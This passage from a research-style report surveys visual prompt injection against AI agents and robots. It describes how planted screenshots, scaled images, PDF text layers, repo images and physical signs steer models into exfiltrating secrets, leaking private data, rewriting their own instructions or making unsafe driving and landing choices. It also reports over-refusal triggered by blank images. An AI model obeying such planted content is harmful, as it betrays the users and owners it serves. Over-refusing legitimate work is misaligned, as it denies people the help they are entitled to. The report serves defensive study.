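| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

Cao and colleagues summarise these results as attack success rates of up to 51% against computer-use agents and 100% against browser agents. The 51% comes from Messenger, which supplied only 23 of the 306 cases. The computer-use agents ran on only some of those, so a few different outcomes would change the figure noticeably.

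The browser agents' rates are not good evidence about images, because the malicious instructions were both visible on the screen and present in the page's HTML, which these agents can read. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, still completed 79% of the Amazon attacks. Only the first two rows of the table come from agents that relied on screenshots, and their completion rates range from 0% to 51%.

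An agent that starts a malicious task may fail to finish it because it lacks a tool or makes a mistake. If it uploads a private file but doesn't delete the original as instructed, the attack counts as incomplete, even though the agent has already leaked the data. Some failures may disappear as agents become more capable. In the researchers' tests, UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate screens, fell for the attacks but wasn't skilled enough to complete them.

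The user's task made a large difference to how agents responded to attacks. In the email tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the attacks when asked to reply to emails, but only 16.7% when asked for a summary. An agent already sending messages has less reason to be suspicious of an instruction to send another. Similarly, Sonnet 3.5 recognised about two thirds of the pop-ups as attacks when summarising news on the BBC site, but in the email tests each version of Sonnet recognised less than 16% of the attacks.

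The position of the instruction mattered less. Attack rates stayed high whether the malicious message appeared in the agent's first screenshot or the agent reached it later, such as in the last email in the inbox. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the later messages and Sonnet 3.7 to the earlier ones.

All of these attacks rely on nobody watching the screen, because a person would easily notice most of the pop-ups. That is a realistic condition for an assistant meant to work unattended. The pop-ups also returned the agent to the normal site afterwards, so the user could receive the glasses and have no reason to check what else had happened.

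### The defences in the test

Cao and colleagues added a warning about malicious instructions to the agents' system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In tests on four of the agents, the warning lowered attack rates on some sites and raised them on others, with no significant effect overall.

They also credit Anthropic's defences for the lower rates of its computer-use agents. Anthropic had trained the models to resist injected instructions and added a layer of protection in the software. But the two groups of agents received different malicious tasks and had different access to the page, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defences. Sonnet 3.7 appeared in both groups. On Amazon it completed 31.7% of attacks as a computer-use agent and 100% as a browser agent, as one would expect if the defences worked. On Messenger the order reversed, with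 46.2% as a computer-use agent and 16.7% as a browser agent.

### Newer models

The models in these tests are now old. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, its report on how that model did in safety tests, on 17 November, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4. Tests of the Anthropic and OpenAI models released shortly before these two show much lower attack rates than VPI-Bench did.

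OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates direct injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, where the instructions come from third-party content such as a web page. OpenAI tests both with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and its successor GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Other models of the same generation may not do as well. Cross (2026) reports a figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If both figures come from the same test, GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra.

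In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a message board full of instructions to do things like disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the board to make it tempting. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in nearly every run. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

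The security company Gray Swan has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI's models, it used 1,810 attacks from its public contests to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed. OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder reports 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 on a Gray Swan test that also allowed 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks or different safeguards, so these figures don't reliably show which models are safer.

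Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations attackers could exploit, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of such situations, at 95% confidence. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The company also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

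A new version can also be less resistant than its predecessor. On most of the VPI-Bench sites, Sonnet 3.7 tried to carry out more of the attacks than the older Sonnet 3.5 did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as having seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its November models, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks come from the user and injections from third parties, so a model may get worse at resisting one but not the other.

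### Are images still the weaker side?

Most of these newer figures don't measure how models handle text that appears only in an image. OpenAI's Gray Swan result combines coding, tool use and computer use into one number, but coding and many other tools don't involve screenshots. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with images, but those images were part of a user's own disallowed request and contained no instructions planted by a third party.

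Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest that screens may be harder to defend than text. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Opus 4.6 also did well in a challenge that Willison describes, in which people emailed an assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant's owner had told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

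Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in two settings based on text and failed fairly often in one based on screens. But the settings also differed in their tasks, tools and attackers, so the failures may not come from reading the screen. A cleaner test would put the same instruction on the same page, once as text and once as a picture, and give both versions to an agent that can read either.

### What happens after many attempts?

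Attackers can usually try more than once. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which gives a success rate of *p* = 0.0021 per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 3.1% after 15 attempts, 19% after 100 and 88% after 1,000.

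Attempts are not always independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. With *p* = 0.178, the formula predicts a success rate of 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. VentureBeat reports that the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The most likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose a model fails 0.42% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. Its average failure rate is still 0.21%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds in a randomly chosen situation is about 49%, compared with 88% if every situation had the same failure rate. The average doesn't show how many situations are ones where repeating the attack won't help.

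The formula can also give a number that is too low, because attackers learn from their failures and some are much better than others. On a copy of a public injection contest, OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The number of attempts also depends on how many people use the assistant. If a thousand users' assistants visit a page with a planted instruction, the attacker gets a thousand attempts by writing one text. These attempts are far from independent, since the assistants may all run the same model. An instruction that gets past the model could work on a large share of the users at once, while one that the model reliably detects will fail nearly everywhere.

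## What can go wrong when an image is uploaded or forwarded?

The person who uploads a picture may be the attacker, or may be passing on an attacker's image without knowing it.

Suppose a customer receives a photographed invoice by email and uploads it to an assistant to find the total. If the sender has hidden an instruction in the picture, the customer is the victim. The sender can't choose the customer's question, so the instruction has to work with whatever the customer asks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built images for this situation in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. Their hidden instructions changed the style, sentiment or point of view of a model's answers, but the answers still drew on what the picture showed.

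An attacker who is also the user has more control, because they write the prompt as well as choose the image, and can try again after a failure. The victim is then the company running the service, another user or someone outside it. Asking the user to confirm each action may protect the customer with the invoice, but it does not stop an attacker, who will simply agree.

Uploaded and forwarded images pass through the same stages. Software opens the file, usually resizes the image, sometimes extracts its text, and sends the image to the vision encoder. The image then stays in the conversation, where it can affect later answers and tool calls.

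### Opening the file

Some files contain more than a person sees when they open them. A PDF can hold a visible page and a separate layer of machine-readable text, which lets people search and copy the words. The two don't have to match. A person reads the page, while an assistant may receive the text layer, the page or both.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also had a sixth problem and several instructions to an AI solver in its text layer. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each received both versions and a request for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when it was present and noted that it wasn't on the printed page. They did not visibly follow the hidden instructions to identify themselves or produce a signature.

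Each assistant saw each version only once, so the test can't give a failure rate. But both ignored hidden text that resembled a command and acted on hidden text that resembled part of the assignment. An extra algebra problem is harmless, while an extra line in an invoice's text layer might lead an assistant to report the wrong amount.

### Resizing the picture

When a service shrinks an image before the model receives it, an attacker can craft the image to show something different once shrunk.

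If the software shrinks a 1920 by 1080 pixel image to 480 by 270 by keeping one pixel from each 4 by 4 block, the model receives 129,600 of the original 2,073,600 pixels, or 6.25%. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the entire image the model receives. The remaining pixels can show an ordinary photograph, and because the altered pixels are spread evenly through it, a person may notice only a slight speckle.

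Most resizing software combines several pixels instead of keeping one, but common methods give some pixels much more weight than others, which makes the attack much easier to hide. If all 16 pixels in a block had equal weight, turning one white pixel black would darken the result by only a sixteenth. The attacker would have to change most of the block, and a person would see the change. Bicubic interpolation, one of the common methods, computes each new pixel from the 16 nearest original pixels. If the software shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction without smoothing it first, each new pixel represents a block of 64, so about three quarters of the original pixels have no effect.

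The attacker's problem has a simple form. Let *O* be the ordinary picture, *T* the small picture that the model should receive, and *S* the resizing function. The attacker looks for a picture *A* that solves

minimise ‖*A* − *O*‖² over *A*, with |*S*(*A*)*ᵢ* − *Tᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

The first part keeps *A* close to the ordinary picture, and the second makes its reduced version almost identical to *T*. Neither part involves the VLM, so the attacker needs to know how the service resizes pictures but doesn't need access to the model's weights. The doubts about whether computed images transfer between models don't apply either.

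Xiao, Chen and colleagues described this kind of attack on image classifiers in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019). In 2020, Quiring and colleagues showed that it works because many resizing methods rely on only a small share of the pixels.

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security company Trail of Bits (2025) used an image-scaling attack to deliver written instructions to VLMs. In the main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrank the picture, instructions became legible, and the model followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The model could do this without asking the user because the test connected it to Zapier, an automation service, using a default configuration that approved every tool call.

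Before each attack, the researchers had to find out how the product resized images, so they sent it test patterns and studied the distortions. They report that the attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI service Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the resized version the model received. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and these products may have changed since August 2025.

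### Reading out the text

A model can also cause harm by reading a picture correctly. *VisualLeakBench* measures how readily four commercial models transcribe private data from images. The researchers made 500 pictures of sticky notes, each with an item such as a password, a phone number or a US Social Security number. In the typed prompt, the user claimed that the note was their own and that they couldn't read the handwriting. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the full item. The researchers repeated the test with a defensive system prompt and also ran it on 25 real screenshots.

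| Model | Sticky notes | Sticky notes, defensive prompt | Real screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16.0% |

On the real screenshots, the defensive prompt stopped the leaks from all four models, including Gemini. But there were so few images that the true leak rate could still be as high as about 13%.

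In 89% of its leaks, Claude gave the full item and then added advice about privacy. A person might follow the advice, but software that saves the answer to a database would save the private data too. GPT-5.2 transcribed every date of birth but none of the access keys for software services, so it seems to have learned to protect only certain formats. Grok-4's low leak rate may be partly due to misreading. In one published example, it left out digits from a Social Security number, and the researchers counted the answer as safe.

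The harm from these leaks depends on who uploads the image. Someone who uploads a picture of their own note learns nothing new from a transcript, and a person with poor eyesight may need one. On a smaller set of 96 images, GPT-5.2's leak rate rose from 36.5% to 72.9% when the user claimed a visual impairment. The model can't check that claim, so a rule strict enough to stop a thief with a stolen photograph would also block a blind user.

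In this test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both leaked more from plain text than from images. On a sample of 48 items given as plain text, GPT-5.2 leaked 66.7% and Gemini leaked 89.6%.

*VisualLeakBench* also asked the models to transcribe images containing harmful requests. GPT-5.2 failed 79.2% of the time and Claude 14.2%. The scoring checked for refusals and then for harmful keywords, so a model could fail by transcribing the text accurately without giving any dangerous information.

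Medical images show more clearly how an innocent person can forward a hostile picture. A scan may pass through several computer systems before a doctor gives it to a model, and the doctor has no reason to check it for writing. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues placed instructions in medical images, some in lettering too small or faint for a person to notice easily. They ran 594 attacks on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Reka Core. All four were vulnerable, and the attacks could make a model overlook a visible lesion. These models are old, but the attack needs no tools or stored data to do harm, because the harm comes from the wrong description.

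### Adding any image at all

Computed perturbations take effect at the next stage, in the vision encoder, but even a blank image can change what a model does. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. None of the requests mentioned an image. The researchers tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, giving 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7.

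To analyse the change, they used two quantities from signal detection theory, which studies how people and machines make yes-or-no decisions. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and larger shares give larger values. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

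The first quantity, *d*′, measures how well the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, *c*, is the refusal threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer refusals. With one version of LLaVA, the blank image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. The model distinguished the two kinds of request as well as before, with *d*′ still at about 1.1, but *c* rose from about 0.26 to 1.11.

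Attaching a blank image can make some models refuse less often, which an attacker can exploit because the image contains nothing for a filter to detect. Other models refuse more often, so ordinary users have more of their harmless requests rejected. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of harmless test requests sent as text alone and 74.1% of the same requests sent with a blank image. It would probably refuse everyday requests less often, because the researchers chose test requests that sound dangerous.

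Photographs shifted the threshold about as much as the blank image did, while neutral text of the same length mostly had a smaller or opposite effect. The change therefore seems to come from the presence of an image, whatever it shows. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not test commercial services or models above 32 billion parameters, so larger systems may behave differently. Still, a company that has tested its model's refusals only with text can't assume that the results hold when a user attaches an image.

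### Staying in the conversation

Chat software typically resends the earlier conversation to the model at each turn, including any images, so a picture uploaded at the start can influence an answer much later.

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* describes an attack in which someone slightly alters an image and posts it online. An unsuspecting user downloads it and gives it to a VLM, which answers ordinary questions normally. When the user later enters a prompt the attacker has planned for, the model outputs a message the attacker chose, such as an advertisement or political propaganda. The researchers report that the attack still works after a long conversation.

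This resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker alters the image instead of the model. A service that checked only the model's first answer about each upload would miss the attack. The tests used open models, and the attack relies on small perturbations, so it may not transfer to closed models.

### Calling tools

When a model can call tools, an attacker's image can cause it to take an action. This is hard to achieve because the model has to output the right function name and arguments in the right format while the user is asking for something else.

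*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier methods that compute pixel changes on other models. Two never produced the required tool call from any of six recent target models, and the third succeeded in at most 10% of cases. This supports the view that hidden pixel changes seldom carry an exact command to a model the attacker can't inspect.

*Repeat-After-Me* describes an attack that uses written words to dictate how the model's reply should begin. The model can then do what the attacker wants and still answer the user, whereas earlier injections tried to make it abandon the user's task for the attacker's. If the wording fails, another AI model rewrites it using the target model's response. The search tries 32 versions per round for up to 50 rounds, or up to 1,600 queries per attack.

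The researchers used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question about its content. In the first test, the system prompt contained private details about a fictional person and an instruction not to reveal them, and the attacker tried to get the model to reveal one. In the second, the attacker tried to get the model to make an exact tool call unrelated to the user's question. The last column of the table shows the same tool-call test with instructions written in the style of VPI-Bench.

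| Model | Private detail | Exact tool call | Exact tool call, VPI-Bench style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% | 1% |

These figures are the share of cases in which the search found a working image, so 47% is not the chance that a single image will succeed. When the researchers reused wordings saved from earlier attacks without further rewriting, the tool-call rate was only 6% for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

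A stranger who emails someone a picture can't test 1,600 versions on that person's assistant and doesn't know what the person will ask it. Chen and colleagues tested whether the attack could work despite each of these obstacles. Images developed against Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 issue the tool call in 20% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. They report that these rates were 43% to 46% of those achieved with images developed directly against those two models. When they moved the wording to a different document with a different question, the attack worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

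The words in these pictures were clearly visible. When the researchers faded them until they almost matched the background, the attack's success rate dropped to zero against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, though Gemini still made the call 77% of the time. A user who looks at the picture therefore has some chance of noticing an attack on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Image scaling could remove that chance, because words that are unreadable in the original can become clear when the picture is reduced.

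Chen and colleagues placed every image in the user's turn. They expect the attack to work less well when the image is marked as tool output, because developers train models to give tool output less weight.

They also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can connect to the chat service Discord. The attacker was another member of the chat channel, who could send the agent messages but had no right to control it. The attacker tried to overwrite files that OpenClaw adds to its system prompt each time it starts. In a simulation, text messages alone achieved this in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and never with GPT-5.5. A text message with an image succeeded in 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% with GPT-5.5.

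The researchers then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent wrote the attacker's sentence into its stored instructions. That sentence approved in advance something the agent would otherwise have refused, and a follow-up message got it to download and run a script. The altered instructions stay in use until someone notices them, even if the attacker deletes the messages from the channel. The attack also relied on the text sent with the image, which was designed to make later content look as if it came from the agent's owner.

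A malicious image can also be stored in a project's files until an agent opens it. In July 2026, Chattopadhyay and Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed Ghostcommit, an attack on coding agents. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how it works. The attacker proposes a change to a software project that adds a PNG image and a text file of coding conventions that refers to the image. Human reviewers seldom open the image, and AI review tools skip images by default. After the project accepts the change, a developer asks a coding agent to do a routine task. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image and follows the instructions in it, copying the project's passwords and access keys into the new code in a disguised form that security scanners don't recognise. If the project is public, the attacker can read them there.

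Chattopadhyay and Ediga also looked at 6,480 proposed changes to 300 busy public projects. According to NSFOCUS, 73% of the accepted changes received no substantive review from a person or a bot. The attack was a proof of concept with no known victims.

The software around the model strongly affected whether the attack worked. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in two coding tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the same conventions and refused, as did every other model the researchers tried there. A model's score on an injection test may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in another company's product.

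Coding agents have also exposed images with no attacker involved. *PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, reports more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers had asked their agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to proposed code changes. GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures, so the agents uploaded them to new public repositories and linked to them. Some of the pictures showed customers' billing records and an internal payments console. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would not have found it.

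## What can a sign, a patch or a false sensor signal make a robot do?

In a physical prompt injection, an attacker places written instructions where a robot's camera will see them. An attacker can also use a patterned object without words or interfere with the sensor itself. The effect of each method depends on how the model controls the robot.

### Planners and direct control

Some robots use a VLM as a planner. It receives a camera image and a request, and outputs a plan in words, such as which object to pick up and where to put it. An ordinary software controller turns each step of the plan into motion. Other robots use a VLA, which outputs the movements itself. For a robot arm, it typically outputs seven numbers at each time step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey both approaches in *Physical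 AI*.

Readable text is a bigger threat to a planner than computed pixel patterns, because a planner processes language well and bases its plan on the text in its input. Pixel patterns are less practical because the robot's camera views them from changing angles, and many planners run on commercial models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

A pattern can misdirect a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) without conveying any meaning. If the pattern shifts the vision encoder's output, the seven numbers that set the robot's movement shift too. Each wrong movement changes the next camera image, so errors can build up. Several VLAs have public weights, which an attacker can use to compute such a pattern.

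The division isn't strict. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that attacks the written reasoning some VLAs produce before they act. Most of the studies below test one design with the attack that suits it, so they don't compare the two designs directly.

### Written notes beside a robot arm

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They gave each photograph to three planners, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, with a command that required putting a fruit in the blue basket. Each model had to name the item to pick up and the basket to put it in. The results cover only these plans, because no robot arm carried them out.

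The researchers tried 20 malicious notes and one harmless greeting, in three arrangements of the table and with three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times per model, or 5,670 trials in total. An attack counted as successful if the plan matched what the note was meant to cause. This happened in 27.0% of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini and 5.0% on Qwen, and never with the greeting. The table averages the results over the three commands.

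| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed the authority of an operator, the system or a safety rule | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradicted the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| Replaced the sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Labelled a place, such as a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that replaced the sorting rule worked only when the command contained one, so a more detailed command gave the attacker something extra to change. That the labels failed is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because none of them named a basket of another colour. A model could take the label to refer to the correct basket.

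The test was also less varied than it looks from the number of trials. The 1,800 attacks on each model covered 180 different combinations, each run ten times. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so the ten runs were probably very similar.

Each model also had to explain its plan briefly, and almost every successful attack came with an explanation that mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore close to a product:

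P(success) ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(obeys | mentions the note).

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207 = 0.05. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that Qwen notices notes and defers to them less often. But the models wrote their explanations after naming the basket. A model that had chosen the wrong basket had little besides the note to cite as a reason, and one that didn't mention the note may still have read it.

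An instruction to ignore text in the scene cut GPT-4o's rate to 6.7% and Gemini's to 0.3%. Covering all text in the photograph before the model received it stopped every attack, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that this would also disable a robot that has to read medicine labels or warehouse shelves.

### Signs for drones and vehicles

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a search to find effective signs. A language model suggests short phrases, software adds them to a set of pictures, and the target model's answers guide the next suggestions. A second search adjusts the wording and colours together. The attacker must be able to query the target model and must know its standing instructions, but doesn't need its weights.

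The attacks targeted GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model. The tasks were choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, finding a particular police car with a drone, and choosing a car's next action. The researchers digitally added signs to drone pictures from simulators and car pictures from a public driving dataset. They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle while another one blocked its path.

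The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on pictures that played no part in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
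| Real vehicle, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the dangerous answer even without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised the rate of dangerous answers by only 18 percentage points. The figures for the real vehicle are counts of commands to drive on, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

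The researchers also flew the drone in a simulator and let the model choose where it landed. The model always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but with a sign declaring the other roof safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance, though both contributed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and the full method, which optimised both, 72.8%. A sign optimised for a single view succeeded 84.4% of the time on that view but 48.4% on new ones.

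Some of these signs don't contradict the operator. When an operator asks for a safe roof, the sign gives false information about which roof is safe. Telling the model to obey only its operator may not help, because a model deceived this way is still following the operator's request.

### Genuine and forged "Road Closed" signs

A filter that examines only a sign can't tell whether it is genuine, because an attacker can put up an identical one. Road workers might put a "Road Closed" sign in front of a damaged bridge, and a thief might put the same sign on an open road to stop a delivery robot. A robot that obeys all text would stop where the thief wants it. Ignoring all text is also dangerous, because a car whose passenger tells it to drive ahead would keep going past the road workers' sign toward the bridge.

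In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could obey legitimate text and ignore planted text. They built agents on seven models to edit images (250 main test cases) and plan household tasks for a robot (100). The text was either helpful, such as a warning that a microwave was out of use, or misleading, such as an order to throw away a credit card the user wanted on a shelf. An agent counted as following the text if its plan moved closer to the text's goal than to the user's, even if the plan didn't carry out the text in full.

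The table gives the average rates, in per cent, before and after the researchers added their own defence.

| Agent's model | Helpful text followed | Misleading text followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 → 99.0 | 8.0 → 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 → 97.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3 → 100.0 | 5.5 → 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 → 98.0 | 11.5 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.0 → 90.0 | 1.5 → 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.0 → 91.0 | 3.0 → 2.3 |
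| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 3.0 → 38.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Without the defence, most agents ignored both misleading and helpful text, although the models could usually read it. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts, so a test that used only attacks would make it look very secure. But it also missed more than 96% of the helpful texts. The researchers report that the household tasks produced the most misled plans, a difference these averages don't show.

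The defence separates perception from decision by calling the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares that list with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan. A simpler filter that removed every embedded instruction from the GPT-4o image editor's input reduced the misleading rate to zero, but it also reduced the helpful rate to zero.

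The researchers also demonstrated the defence on a real robot arm but did not measure success rates. An undefended GPT-4o agent moved a toy rabbit despite a handwritten warning that its paint was wet. It also refused a legitimate task because of words in a nearby artwork. With the defence, it followed the warning and ignored the words in the artwork.

In edited street scenes, the defended agent stopped at a "Road Closed" sign and ignored a billboard with an instruction to turn. A forged closure sign would be harder to detect because it has the same message as a real one. The agent can sometimes use the surroundings to identify a false sign. In a landing test, the defended agent rejected a sign that labeled a roof safe because there were people on the roof. An empty road behind a forged closure sign would give the agent no similar reason to reject the sign.

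A mistake in the decision step could also be worse than having no defence. If that step classifies the text as helpful, the final call plans from the text alone, not the user's request. An attacker whose text is misclassified as helpful therefore takes over the whole task.

A partial solution is to let unverified signs make a robot more cautious but never less so. A forged closure sign could then delay the robot, but a sign declaring a roof safe would have no effect. The rule doesn't work for every legitimate sign, because road workers sometimes direct traffic onto the wrong side of the road to get around an obstruction. Checking who gave an instruction doesn't solve the problem either. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker can accept commands only from members of a household, but that a public street has no fixed group of trusted people.

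### Patterns that make a robot fail

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed a square pattern that disrupts VLAs without needing a hidden backdoor in the model. The pattern covers about 5% of the camera image, and they pasted it where it didn't hide the objects in the task. They built it on one open VLA, OpenVLA-7B, and tested it on others.

To explain why such a patch might transfer, they assume that the two models' image features are related by

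*g*(*x*) = *z*(*x*)*A* + *e*(*x*),

where *z*(*x*) is the list of features from the model used to build the patch, *g*(*x*) is the list from the target, *A* is a matrix that converts one into the other, and *e*(*x*) is what the conversion misses. If the patch changes *z* by Δ*z*, the change in the target satisfies

‖Δ*g*‖ ≥ σ‖Δ*z*‖ − ε.

Here σ is the smallest factor by which *A* can scale a vector, and ε is the most that *e* can change. If σ isn't close to zero and ε is small, a large disturbance in one model must therefore disturb the other. The researchers found that a single conversion explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. The unexplained variation could make ε large, so the formula shows how transfer can happen but doesn't guarantee it.

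The results fit this account. The researchers tested each target on 400 attempts at household tasks in a simulator. On a close relative of OpenVLA-7B, the patch cut task success from 98.25% to 5.75%. On four relatives trained separately for different groups of tasks, it cut success from 97% to 43.5%. On π0, a VLA with a different design and training data, success fell only from 92% to 86%. A patch built on a version of OpenVLA trained with recordings of real robots did less damage to the relatives and slightly more to π0. The researchers measured these effects in the simulator too.

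The effect of a patch depends on its pattern. On OpenVLA-7B, a patch of random noise lowered the success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the computed patch lowered it to 0.5%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, covered a ball with a radius of 3 cm in a pattern they had optimised against π0 and another VLA, RDT, using only the models' outputs. In a simulator with 13 tasks, the ball reduced π0's success rate from about three quarters to just over a third on a clear table. With clutter and changing light, the rate fell from about 35% to 2%.

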